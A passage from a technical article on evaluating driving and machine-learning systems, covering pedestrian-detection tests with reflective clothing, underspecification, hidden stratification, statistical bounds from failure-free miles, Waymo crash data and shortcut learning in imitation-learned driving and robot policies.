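| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V and CX-5 never slowed for the dummy with strips. The researchers added the strips to black clothes, so plain black clothes are the most informative comparison. At 20 lux, the CX-5 reduced its speed by 84 per cent for the dummy in plain black clothes and the CR-V by 39 per cent, but neither slowed when the strips were added. Without road lighting, the CR-V did not slow for either outfit, so its results in that condition don't show whether the strips had an effect.

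The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its trials, the CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Forester in 2 per cent. These rates cover every outfit and lighting level, so they do not measure the effect of strips alone. The samples are small, at 53 to 59 trials per car, and Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests. Still, two of the cars never braked for strips at any of the three lighting levels but did brake for plain black clothes at some of them, which is hard to explain by chance.

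The cause is less clear. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole human form, but they leave open whether the hardware was insufficient or the detection algorithms too brittle, so the experiment does not establish that either car had learned a shortcut. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that clothing can affect braking, which a test that always uses the same clothes cannot reveal.

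The standard IIHS test was of that kind. Its adult and child dummies both wore black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned "advanced" under the night-time ratings that IIHS issued before 2024. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026), a protocol from the European car-rating programme, takes its adult and child pedestrian targets from a single ISO standard, and the US braking rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, refers to one specification for its pedestrian mannequin. A fixed dummy makes results comparable between cars and laboratories, but Kidd and Spivey warn that it "may encourage narrow design" of the algorithms and recommend that test bodies vary the clothing.

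Euro NCAP has reached a similar view of its own tests. Its representative Adriano Palao told Auto Express that some manufacturers had tuned their systems to do well in its tests rather than in real situations. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes the remedy of adding "robustness layers" that vary the standard scenarios. For frontal collisions, the headings in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) are speed, initial position, infrastructure and clutter, obstruction, and glare; clothing is not included. These layers should identify systems that work only when the scene is uncluttered and clearly visible.

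### Missing attributes, tied attributes and coarse bins

A taxonomy can fail to separate two rules in three different ways, and an engineer needs a different remedy for each.

An attribute may be missing from the list, as clothing was from the grid of 240 tests. The engineer cannot find this gap by analysing the suite's records, because nobody recorded the attribute. They need an outside source, such as a crash report, an inspection of the network or a specialist who thinks of roadworkers.

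Two attributes may both be on the list but always vary together. The IIHS experiment has a small gap of this sort. It used low and high beams, but tested high beams only with black clothes and no road lighting. High beams helped the CR-V and the CX-5 slow when the clothes were black, but the trials don't show whether they would have helped with strips. The strips also always appeared on black cloth, whereas roadworkers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. Kidd and Spivey note that the brighter background might preserve the human outline, and leave this for further research.

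An engineer can find many ties by counting how often each pair of values occurs together in the suite. Full pairwise coverage removes every tie between two attributes, but it can leave ties among three. For example, if attributes p, q and r each have the values 0 and 1, the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 include all 12 pairs of values. In all four, r is 1 exactly when p and q differ, so a rule that uses r and a rule that checks whether p and q differ will pass the same tests. Telling the two rules apart requires another combination, such as 111.

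The remaining gap arises when an attribute has too few values, so that one test stands for situations that the system responds to differently. If the only clothing values are "matt" and "reflective", a dummy wearing either the reflective jacket or the reflective strips covers "reflective". But the CX-5 slowed by 53 to 62 per cent for the jacket and not at all for the strips, so the result would depend on which one the test used. Similarly, a single value for "lit crossing" would combine 10 lux, where the CX-5 slowed by 31 per cent for black clothes, with 20 lux, where it slowed by 84 per cent.

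Bins can also hide differences between objects. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed 14 roadside objects, one at a time, half a metre into the lane of a simulated road, leaving about 8 metres free. A driving policy called TFv6 drove cleanly past twelve of them in all 36 runs. It refused to pass the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair, in two of three runs each. Three runs per object are too few for a reliable rate, particularly as the simulator does not repeat runs exactly. But a suite with a single entry for "object at roadside" could easily have used the traffic cone, which TFv6 passed cleanly every time.

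To find out whether a bin is too coarse, the engineer has to test several examples within it and compare the results. Splitting every bin would make the grid unmanageable, so the engineer still has to guess which distinctions matter to the system.

### Equal test scores from different models

When two rules could pass the same tests, training does not always produce the same one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave an early and wide-ranging demonstration of this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data (unseen examples from the same source as the training data). A pipeline that selects only for that score chooses arbitrarily among these models, which may behave very differently on data from other sources.

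One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The values β = 0.35 per day with D = 10 days, and β = 0.75 per day with D = 2 days, both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. The two versions fit the early data equally well, and more data from the same weeks would not help to choose between them. But the first predicts that about 36 per cent of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts about 6 per cent.

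D'Amour and colleagues trained an image-recognition network, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. On ordinary test pictures the 50 copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

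Tests like the pixelated pictures are called *stress tests* because they examine behaviour that the ordinary score does not constrain. The spread was much smaller when the researchers changed brightness instead, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Training had evidently constrained how the network handled brightness much more than how it handled pixelation.

For a car maker, this suggests that a stress test passed by one version of a network is weak evidence about the next version, even if the data and the ordinary score are unchanged. It also suggests training several copies and checking where they disagree. Agreement is less informative, because every copy may learn the same spurious feature if it improves the score on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this case from underspecification. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied heavily on ink marks that doctors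 had drawn around suspicious patches. Such marks improve the score as long as the test pictures also have them.

Bulat and colleagues report a recent example of driving policies that scored similarly but behaved differently. They placed two parked cars on either side of a simulated road and narrowed the gap between them from 3.64 metres to zero. Each policy drove three times at each of twelve widths, of which eight were passable and four were blocked. Its score was the share of the route it completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

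| Policy | Average score, passable widths | Stops, blocked widths | Contacts, blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 78.1 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| TFv6 | 76.9 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The four policies scored within 2.6 points of each other on the passable widths, but on the blocked widths two stopped every time and the other two hit the parked cars every time. Scores from a suite with only passable gaps would barely have shown this difference, because a car that checks for room and a car that always drives on can both get through a wide gap.

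The example is less clear-cut than the table of rules for the crossing. TFv6 refused 8 of its 24 runs on passable widths, so someone who watched the individual runs would have noticed differences before any gap closed. The four policies also have different designs, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of one network. And each policy may be one of many that its training could have produced. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, shows that if copies of one model differ by seed, it takes a larger difference between two individual models to support the claim that one method is better.

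In one sweep from the same experiments, the listed variable was probably not the one that mattered. Bulat and colleagues varied how far a roadside vending machine and two waste bins reached into the lane. TFv6 failed to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including runs in which nothing reached into the lane, but it passed cleanly every time when the objects reached farthest. The researchers suspect that it was reacting to the clutter, which was present throughout the sweep. *Fail2Drive* (2026), the driving benchmark they built on, compares seven driving models on ordinary and altered routes. It reports widespread shortcut learning and concludes that existing evaluations rarely include such changes.

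### When a taxonomy or recorded driving is enough

Engineers have good reasons to use taxonomies despite these gaps. They can turn a requirement such as "stop for a child crossing at night" into a named category with its own tests. They can then rerun those tests after each software update and, if one fails, tell which requirement it affects. Assessors can also review a list of categories and object to what is missing, whereas they can't review ten million kilometres of video. Kidd and Spivey could criticise standard mannequins partly because test bodies publish what the mannequins look like.

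*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of driving behaviours and argues that a coverage score over such a taxonomy would give a "tractable, standards-aligned coverage argument suitable for public disclosure". It also cautions that gaps in the published literature do not show what companies do internally. A maker may well run stress tests that it does not disclose.

For some components, covering the list comes close to covering what the system can use. In a modular system, a pedestrian's jacket can affect the planner only by changing a quantity the planner receives, such as position, speed or class. If the tests vary all of these quantities independently and in fine enough steps, including how they change over time, the planner has no unlisted input left to depend on. This reasoning does not apply to the perception network.

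Recorded driving has a different advantage because properties vary in it without anyone having to think of them. A fleet that drives past enough roadworks will record people wearing reflective strips on both orange and yellow cloth, in about the proportions that cars encounter on the road. If c and s often disagree on real roads, they will also disagree in the recordings, and a policy that relies on s will make visible errors.

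D'Amour and colleagues describe success on held-out data as a guarantee about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. That guarantee is enough if the car will drive in conditions like those in the recordings, the overall error rate is what matters, and the sample is large enough to include the disagreements. A system that dims the headlamps for oncoming traffic might meet these requirements, since an occasional error does little harm.

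Emergency braking is harder to justify this way. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 wears reflective strips and the system misses every pedestrian who wears them. Its average detection rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points, but the pedestrians it misses for this reason are all people who work in the road.

The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease, varying only the starting values in the last stage of training. The confidence scores of two copies matched their accuracy to nearly the same degree on the four camera types in the training data, but to clearly different degrees on a fifth type that was not in the data. A driving policy may face a comparable change when the car goes on sale in a country with different road markings.

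A team can add some of the variety of real roads to its grid by randomly changing the dummy's clothes, the markings and the background between runs. This can break correlations that nobody has noticed, but it makes failures harder to explain because several properties change at once.

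## What average scores and accumulated miles can hide

An average score weights each kind of situation by how often it occurs in the test data. A system can therefore fail badly in a rare situation and still score well.

Suppose engineers run a pedestrian detector on 10,000 video frames, each showing one pedestrian. In 2 per cent of the frames, the pedestrian wears reflective strips.

| Frames | Share of frames | Detection rate | Misses |
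|---|---|---|---|
| No strips | 98% | 99.5% | 49 |
| Strips | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| All | 100% | 98.5% | 149 |

The average of 98.5 per cent hides the fact that two thirds of the misses come from the one frame in fifty that has strips. The average can rise while detection in those frames gets worse. If retraining raises detection to 99.9 per cent without strips but cuts it to 35 per cent with them, the average rises to 98.6 per cent.

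*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group, or min_g Acc_g for groups g. In this example it falls from 50 to 35 per cent, so it would reveal the damage. But it works only for groups that someone has defined and labelled, and it is noisy when groups are small. Suppose a detector's true accuracy is 95 per cent in each of 20 groups, and engineers test 40 frames per group. There is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one group will score 87.5 per cent or less, so a poor result in a small group is worth checking on a second sample.

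A requirement that covers only the average has the same weakness. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Hans-Werner Wiesbrock imagines a train whose detector may overlook no more than one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the target. Wiesbrock argues that tests should have to show the required rate for each group separately.

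### Chest drains and hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases which affect how a model trains or performs. The paper examines a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition, and then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present.

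The researchers scored the network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, 80 per cent had a drain, so patients who were already receiving treatment dominated the average. An untreated collapsed lung can be life-threatening, and those were the cases in which the network did worst. (With that share of drains, the two scores should average about 0.91 if the comparison patients were the same, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

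A network can do worse on one slice of the test data without having learned a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures but only about 90 per cent of the 38 subtle ones. Those fractures were rare and hard to see, which is enough to explain the lower figure.

Engineers may also find a failing slice and blame the wrong property. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) suspected that chest drains were part of the reason, because the share of patients with drains differed by sex. The gap was significant when drains were distributed as they were in the data (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers balanced the test for drains (p > 0.1). This suggests that drains accounted for much of the gap, though some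 of it may have remained. A team that had recorded only the patients' sex could not have discovered this.

Newer kinds of model have the problem too. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that performance collapses on particular diagnoses. It repeats its main result on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, because the labels in the older collection come from written reports and can be wrong. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that slicing by recorded attributes cannot find failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. Some researchers therefore use algorithms that look for failing slices without relying on recorded attributes.

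### What a run without failures supports

Engineers often have no failures to analyse, only a number of successful trials. Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer rules out every value that would have made a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

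(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Running 300 trials without a failure therefore bounds the failure rate at about 1 per cent, and running 3,000 bounds it at about 0.1 per cent.

A test without failures puts a bound on the average failure rate, but the bound is looser for rare kinds of encounter. If a detector handles 10,000 random encounters without a miss, its overall failure rate is at most about 0.03 per cent. A kind of encounter that makes up 2 per cent of the total appears only about 200 times, so the bound for that kind is 1.5 per cent. For a kind that makes up one encounter in 10,000, there is practically no bound, because a detector that failed on it every time would still have a 37 per cent chance of finishing the test without a miss.

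The trials also have to be random draws from the conditions the claim covers. In the earlier example, the system passed 240 pedestrian tests in which every dummy wore matt clothing. Dividing 3 by 240 gives 1.25 per cent, but that does not bound the failure rate on real roads, because the engineers took the tests from a grid and never varied the clothing.

### Miles and fatal crashes

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to road testing by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. An automated fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

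Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed for two harder tasks: estimating a rate to within 20 per cent, and showing that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The second distance gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
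| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock call these results optimistic because the calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. They conclude that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulation, where engineers can sample rare events more often.

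Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has since come close to the 275 million miles, mostly while carrying paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report on tucson.com, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. The human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so this death counts too. A single death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

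For more common outcomes, the miles are good evidence. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95 per cent reduction (about 3 crashes instead of 58). Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the US regulator and adjusted the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive. The human rate excludes freeways, so the comparison does not show how the system performs on them.

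### Estimating how much remains unseen

Failure counts give no information about situations the car has never encountered. The Good–Turing method estimates how common such situations are from recorded scenes. If f₁ types of scene occur exactly once among n recorded scenes, the chance that the next scene belongs to an unseen type is about f₁/n.

If one scene is removed from the collection at random, its type is missing from the remaining scenes only if that type occurred once, and the chance of that is f₁/n. If the scenes are independent draws from the same source, the next scene has almost the same chance of being a type not yet in the collection.

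With 120 such types in 10,000 scenes, the estimate is 1.2 per cent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.62/n, or a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 scenes. The estimate is the share of future scenes that will be of unseen types, and there could be one such type or several hundred. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), existing results apply only to the total probability of everything unseen.

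The estimate also depends on how the engineer sorts the same recordings into types. Suppose 90 of the 120 types differ from a common type only in the weather. If the engineer removes weather from the taxonomy, those 90 merge into the common types and the estimate drops to 0.3 per cent. If the engineer adds the registration number of the nearest car, almost every scene becomes its own type and the estimate approaches 100 per cent.

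In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) saw this effect in readings from wearable motion sensors. They measured the share of use that falls in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Their 1,533 five-second recordings covered 14 activities. Dividing the recordings further by sensor tilt gave 44 states, and adding movement intensity gave 78. The share in thinly covered states rose with each division.

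They divided a separate set of 1,674 recordings even more finely and found that about 95 per cent of those were in states with fewer than five examples. They got nearly the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and took the agreement as evidence of a general property of deployed systems. The agreement is weak evidence, because a fine enough division will put 95 per cent of almost any dataset in such states. They also calculated the shares from recorded frequencies, so any state that was never recorded had a probability of zero.

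A property missing from the taxonomy has no effect on a Good–Turing estimate. If the taxonomy omits clothing, a pedestrian in reflective strips on a lit crossing counts as another "pedestrian on a lit crossing", which the fleet has already recorded thousands of times.

### Modelling the ODD as a probability distribution

The mix of test cases can change a score even when the system stays the same. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86 per cent. For Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of cats to dogs at 4 to 3, the right figure is 90.7 per cent.

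Wiesbrock's proposal, published in September 2026, is to include the proportions in the ODD. Engineers divide the ODD into classes by listed attributes, give each class a probability of occurring, and draw test cases at random according to those probabilities. There are too many combinations of attributes to enter each probability by hand, so engineers specify a distribution for each attribute and functions for dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians in rain. Software then computes the probability of each combination.

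This allows the team to fix the number of tests in advance. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the lower rate that the team expects. Then the team needs

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here α is the risk of rejecting a system that has the expected failure rate, β is the risk of accepting one whose rate is at the limit, and each z is the corresponding value from the normal distribution. If p₀ is 1 in 1,000, p is half that and both risks are 5 per cent, the team needs about 31,500 tests. Under the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests are enough, but the system must complete all of them without a failure, and a system with the expected failure rate has only a 22 per cent chance of doing so.

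The formula treats each test as an independent random draw that the system either passes or fails. It also requires the classes to cover the whole ODD, with probabilities that match real conditions. Wiesbrock asks engineers to keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. He concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

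An unlisted decision variable breaks the requirement for equal failure rates within a class. How much this matters depends on where the test cases come from. If engineers take them at random from real footage, reflective strips will appear about as often as they do on the road, and the average will still be correct. Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation because labelled footage takes a long time to collect. But if the simulator has no pedestrian model with strips, none of its runs will include one.

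### Repeated scenes, new software and new cities

Test data are rarely as independent as these formulas assume. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames of a pedestrian in each of 100 encounters, and a detector succeeds on all 3,000 frames. If the frames from each encounter always succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is 100 and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Repetition also makes a Good–Turing estimate too low. When each rare situation fills 30 frames, no type occurs exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero. Counting encounters instead of frames removes most of this error, but a fleet that passes the same junctions every day still repeats much the same trials.

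After a software update, it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence of safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, describes the ideal case as "invariance of everything, so that all evidence collected is certainly relevant". Suppose a fleet has driven 271 million miles but only the last 20 million with its current software. If no one died in those 20 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Counting the earlier miles in full assumes that no update made the system worse. The post also suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence that a maker already had from its other safety work. This is more realistic than assuming no prior confidence, but the result depends on how well founded that confidence was.

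Results can also differ between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68 per cent lower than human drivers'. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample there was small.

Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its own analysis in June. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a crash that caused serious injury. Human drivers in the area would have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance on average, so a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 15 per cent chance of having none. The evidence for safety in Atlanta therefore still comes largely from miles driven elsewhere. Clubic reports that Waymo operates in 15 cities, ten of which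 are not in the analysis.

Engineers can re-weight existing results to estimate performance in a new city when only the proportions differ. In the example at the start of this section, if 5 per cent of pedestrians in the new city wear strips instead of 2 per cent, the expected detection rate falls from 98.5 to 97.0 per cent. Engineers can calculate this before the first car arrives, but only if someone has recorded who wears strips and the detector's success rates with and without them are the same there.

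## Shortcuts found in driving and robot-control policies

Learned policies have often matched expert recordings closely but failed once they took control. In many of these cases, the failure came from an input that engineers had added to help the policy, such as the car's own speed or a few earlier camera frames.

### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two policies that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so it is on in almost every recorded frame in which the driver is braking. The first policy can therefore reproduce the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy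 brakes, so the policy never starts to brake. The second policy cannot use the light and learns to respond to pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues used the car only as an illustration. For their measurements, they built an equivalent of the light into five standard test problems: MountainCar (in which a weak car has to get up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and three Atari games. They tested two versions of each problem, using the same networks and expert demonstrations. Only one version included the previous action in the policy's input, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen.

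All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data. When they took control, the policies that were not given the previous action came closer to the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the digit had the lower error on held-out data but scored worse in play, so an engineer comparing the two on recordings would have picked the worse policy.

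The paper explains this with two probabilities. Imitation learning estimates p(A | X), the chance that the expert takes action A when the observation is X. Once the policy is in control, its own actions help produce X, so it needs p(A | do(X)), the chance that the expert would take action A if someone set X from outside. Suppose the driver brakes in 10 per cent of all frames and in 95 per cent of frames with the light on. Then p(brake | light on) is 0.95. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would brake no more than usual, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 0.10.

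De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove a shorter distance, 145 units against 269, and averaged more collisions, 6.49 against 3.38, though the collision counts varied widely. Worse driving with more information is a symptom of causal confusion, but the results don't show what in the past path the policy relied on.

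### Policies that repeat their last action

A policy can easily learn to rely on its previous action, a spurious feature, because control usually changes slowly. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, and a driver switches between braking and not braking four times in a minute. The rule "repeat the last action" agrees with the driver in 596 of 600 decisions, or 99.3 per cent. It is wrong only the four times the driver responded to something. Researchers call this reliance on the previous action the *copycat problem*.

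The policy can copy its last action without receiving it as an input, because earlier camera frames show how the car was moving. Engineers include those frames because a single image doesn't show how fast another car is going, or that a pedestrian has just walked behind a van. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, trained policies on 100 hours of driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. In dense traffic, policies that received only the current image completed an average of 13.1 episodes out of 100 (25 routes in four kinds of weather), while policies that also received six earlier frames completed 34.1.

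So the history helped, but in many of the remaining failures the car stopped for an obstacle and never started again. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, trace this *inertia problem* to a 2019 study by Codevilla and colleagues. At ten frames a second, a car that waits 30 seconds at a red light adds 300 frames to the training data. It stays still in 299 of them and pulls away in one. A policy that has learned "if stationary, stay stationary" therefore makes only one error in 300 on such recordings. In closed-loop driving, it makes that error at the first green light, and because the car is still stationary in the next frame, the policy keeps it there.

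Samsami and colleagues count a run as an inertia failure if the car is almost motionless for at least 15 seconds before time runs out. They also report collisions, because a policy can avoid inertia by accelerating more, which makes collisions more likely.

Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy kept it moving, and replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one. The view ahead was unchanged, but the car now seemed to be standing still. The policy switched to stopping in 40.88 per cent of cases, although the researchers saw nothing in these scenes that called for a stop. The copied frames also froze all the other traffic, which never happens in footage from a moving car, so the unusual input may have caused some of the stops. Copying is still the more likely explanation for most of them, because a policy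 that was copying would stop rather than, say, swerve.

### Good driving scores with little use of the camera

Open-loop benchmarks often score a driving policy by the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's path. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models got competitive results without camera images, using only navigation signals and *ego status* (the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration).

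For example, suppose a policy always plans to continue straight ahead at the current speed. In 95 per cent of recorded clips, the driver does exactly that, and the error is zero. In the other 5 per cent, the driver starts braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, as at the pedestrian crossing described earlier. After two seconds, the planned position is ½ × 3.4 × 2² = 6.8 metres too far ahead. The policy never brakes, but its average error over all clips is only 0.34 metres.

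Ego status can even help a policy on clips in which the driver brakes. If a clip begins half a second after the driver pressed the pedal, the car is already slowing, and the policy can predict more braking without any information about the pedestrian. In closed-loop testing, no human starts braking first, so the car isn't already slowing when the policy has to decide whether to brake.

Navigation signals can also become a shortcut. Engineers may show a policy where to go by supplying a *target point*, a position further along the route. The *target-point shortcut* is the rule "steer at the point". On a straight road, this is nearly the same as following the lane. It also brings a car that has drifted sideways back to the route, which can look like skilled recovery. The rule fails when the direct line to the point leaves the lane. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the line to a point 40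 metres further along the road passes about 4 metres inside the centre of the lane. If the points are only 10 metres apart, the line stays within about 25 centimetres of the centre. A benchmark with closely spaced points would therefore not reveal the shortcut, even in closed-loop testing.

The move towards closed-loop benchmarks has not settled what current models rely on, as the Fail2Drive results showed. Oh and Lee also cite CausalDriveBench, a benchmark on which driving VLAs that answered questions about causes more accurately did not predict trajectories more accurately. Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the pedestrian from the images that six released policies received.

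### Driving models that reason in words

Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before choosing an action. This reasoning can be counterfactual, meaning that it describes how events would have gone without a particular cause. Developers hope counterfactual reasoning will make the models' decisions depend on real causes of danger.

Oh and Lee tested this on five openly available vision-language models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model on accident videos, one with a counterfactual reasoning step and one without. After describing the scene, the model had to choose whether to stop, slow down or keep its speed.

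With the extra step, all five models did better on videos where stopping was correct and worse on videos where keeping speed was correct. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent on the first kind and fell from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent on the second. On normal driving videos without accidents, the same model chose to stop or slow down in 69 per cent of cases with the extra step and 25 per cent without it. A test that contained only situations requiring a stop would have shown a clear improvement.

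The researchers then masked parts of the frames before each collision. People changed their decisions much more often when the researchers masked the object that caused the accident than when they masked something irrelevant. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning changed its decision in 52.4 per cent of cases when they masked the cause, 54.6 per cent when they masked an irrelevant object and 51.9 per cent when they masked a patch of background. Decisions this unstable could hide a modest dependence on the cause, but the results give no evidence that the written reasoning made the model base its decision on the right object.

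Oh and Lee found a similar shift towards caution in planned paths. In 1,676 recorded cases, the car moved sideways by at least half a metre. The model without counterfactual reasoning planned such a move in 18.9 per cent of these cases, and the model with it did so in 5.6 per cent. Most paths in the dataset are straight, so a model that rarely plans to turn or change lane can still have a low average error. Oh and Lee suggest this may explain some of the gains others have reported for counterfactual reasoning. Their own results come from fairly small, open models and may not hold for larger commercial ones.

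### Robot arms that follow the camera view

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a general-purpose policy for a robot arm may take its task from the scene instead of the written instruction. In a simulator, three policies given the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" all went to pick up a Coke can. The policies had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot demonstrations that many groups collected separately. The spoon task and the Coke task come from different collections in the pool.

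Each collection in the pool tends to have its own tasks, backgrounds and camera positions. A scene's appearance therefore narrows down the possible tasks, and a policy can do well on familiar combinations of scene and task while making little use of the instruction.

Xing and colleagues put this in mathematical form. Let u be the task and v the camera view, and suppose that two equally large collections share no tasks and no views. Within each collection, task and view vary independently. The view then reveals which collection a demonstration belongs to, which is one bit of information about the task. The researchers divide this by the average entropy of u and v (entropy measures, in bits, how varied something is):

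2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here I is the shared information, H is entropy and C is the sum of the four entropies within the collections. If each collection has one task and one view, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the view determines the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The view still identifies the collection with certainty, but the result is lower because the view leaves more about the task undetermined. I can fall below one bit only if the collections share tasks or views.

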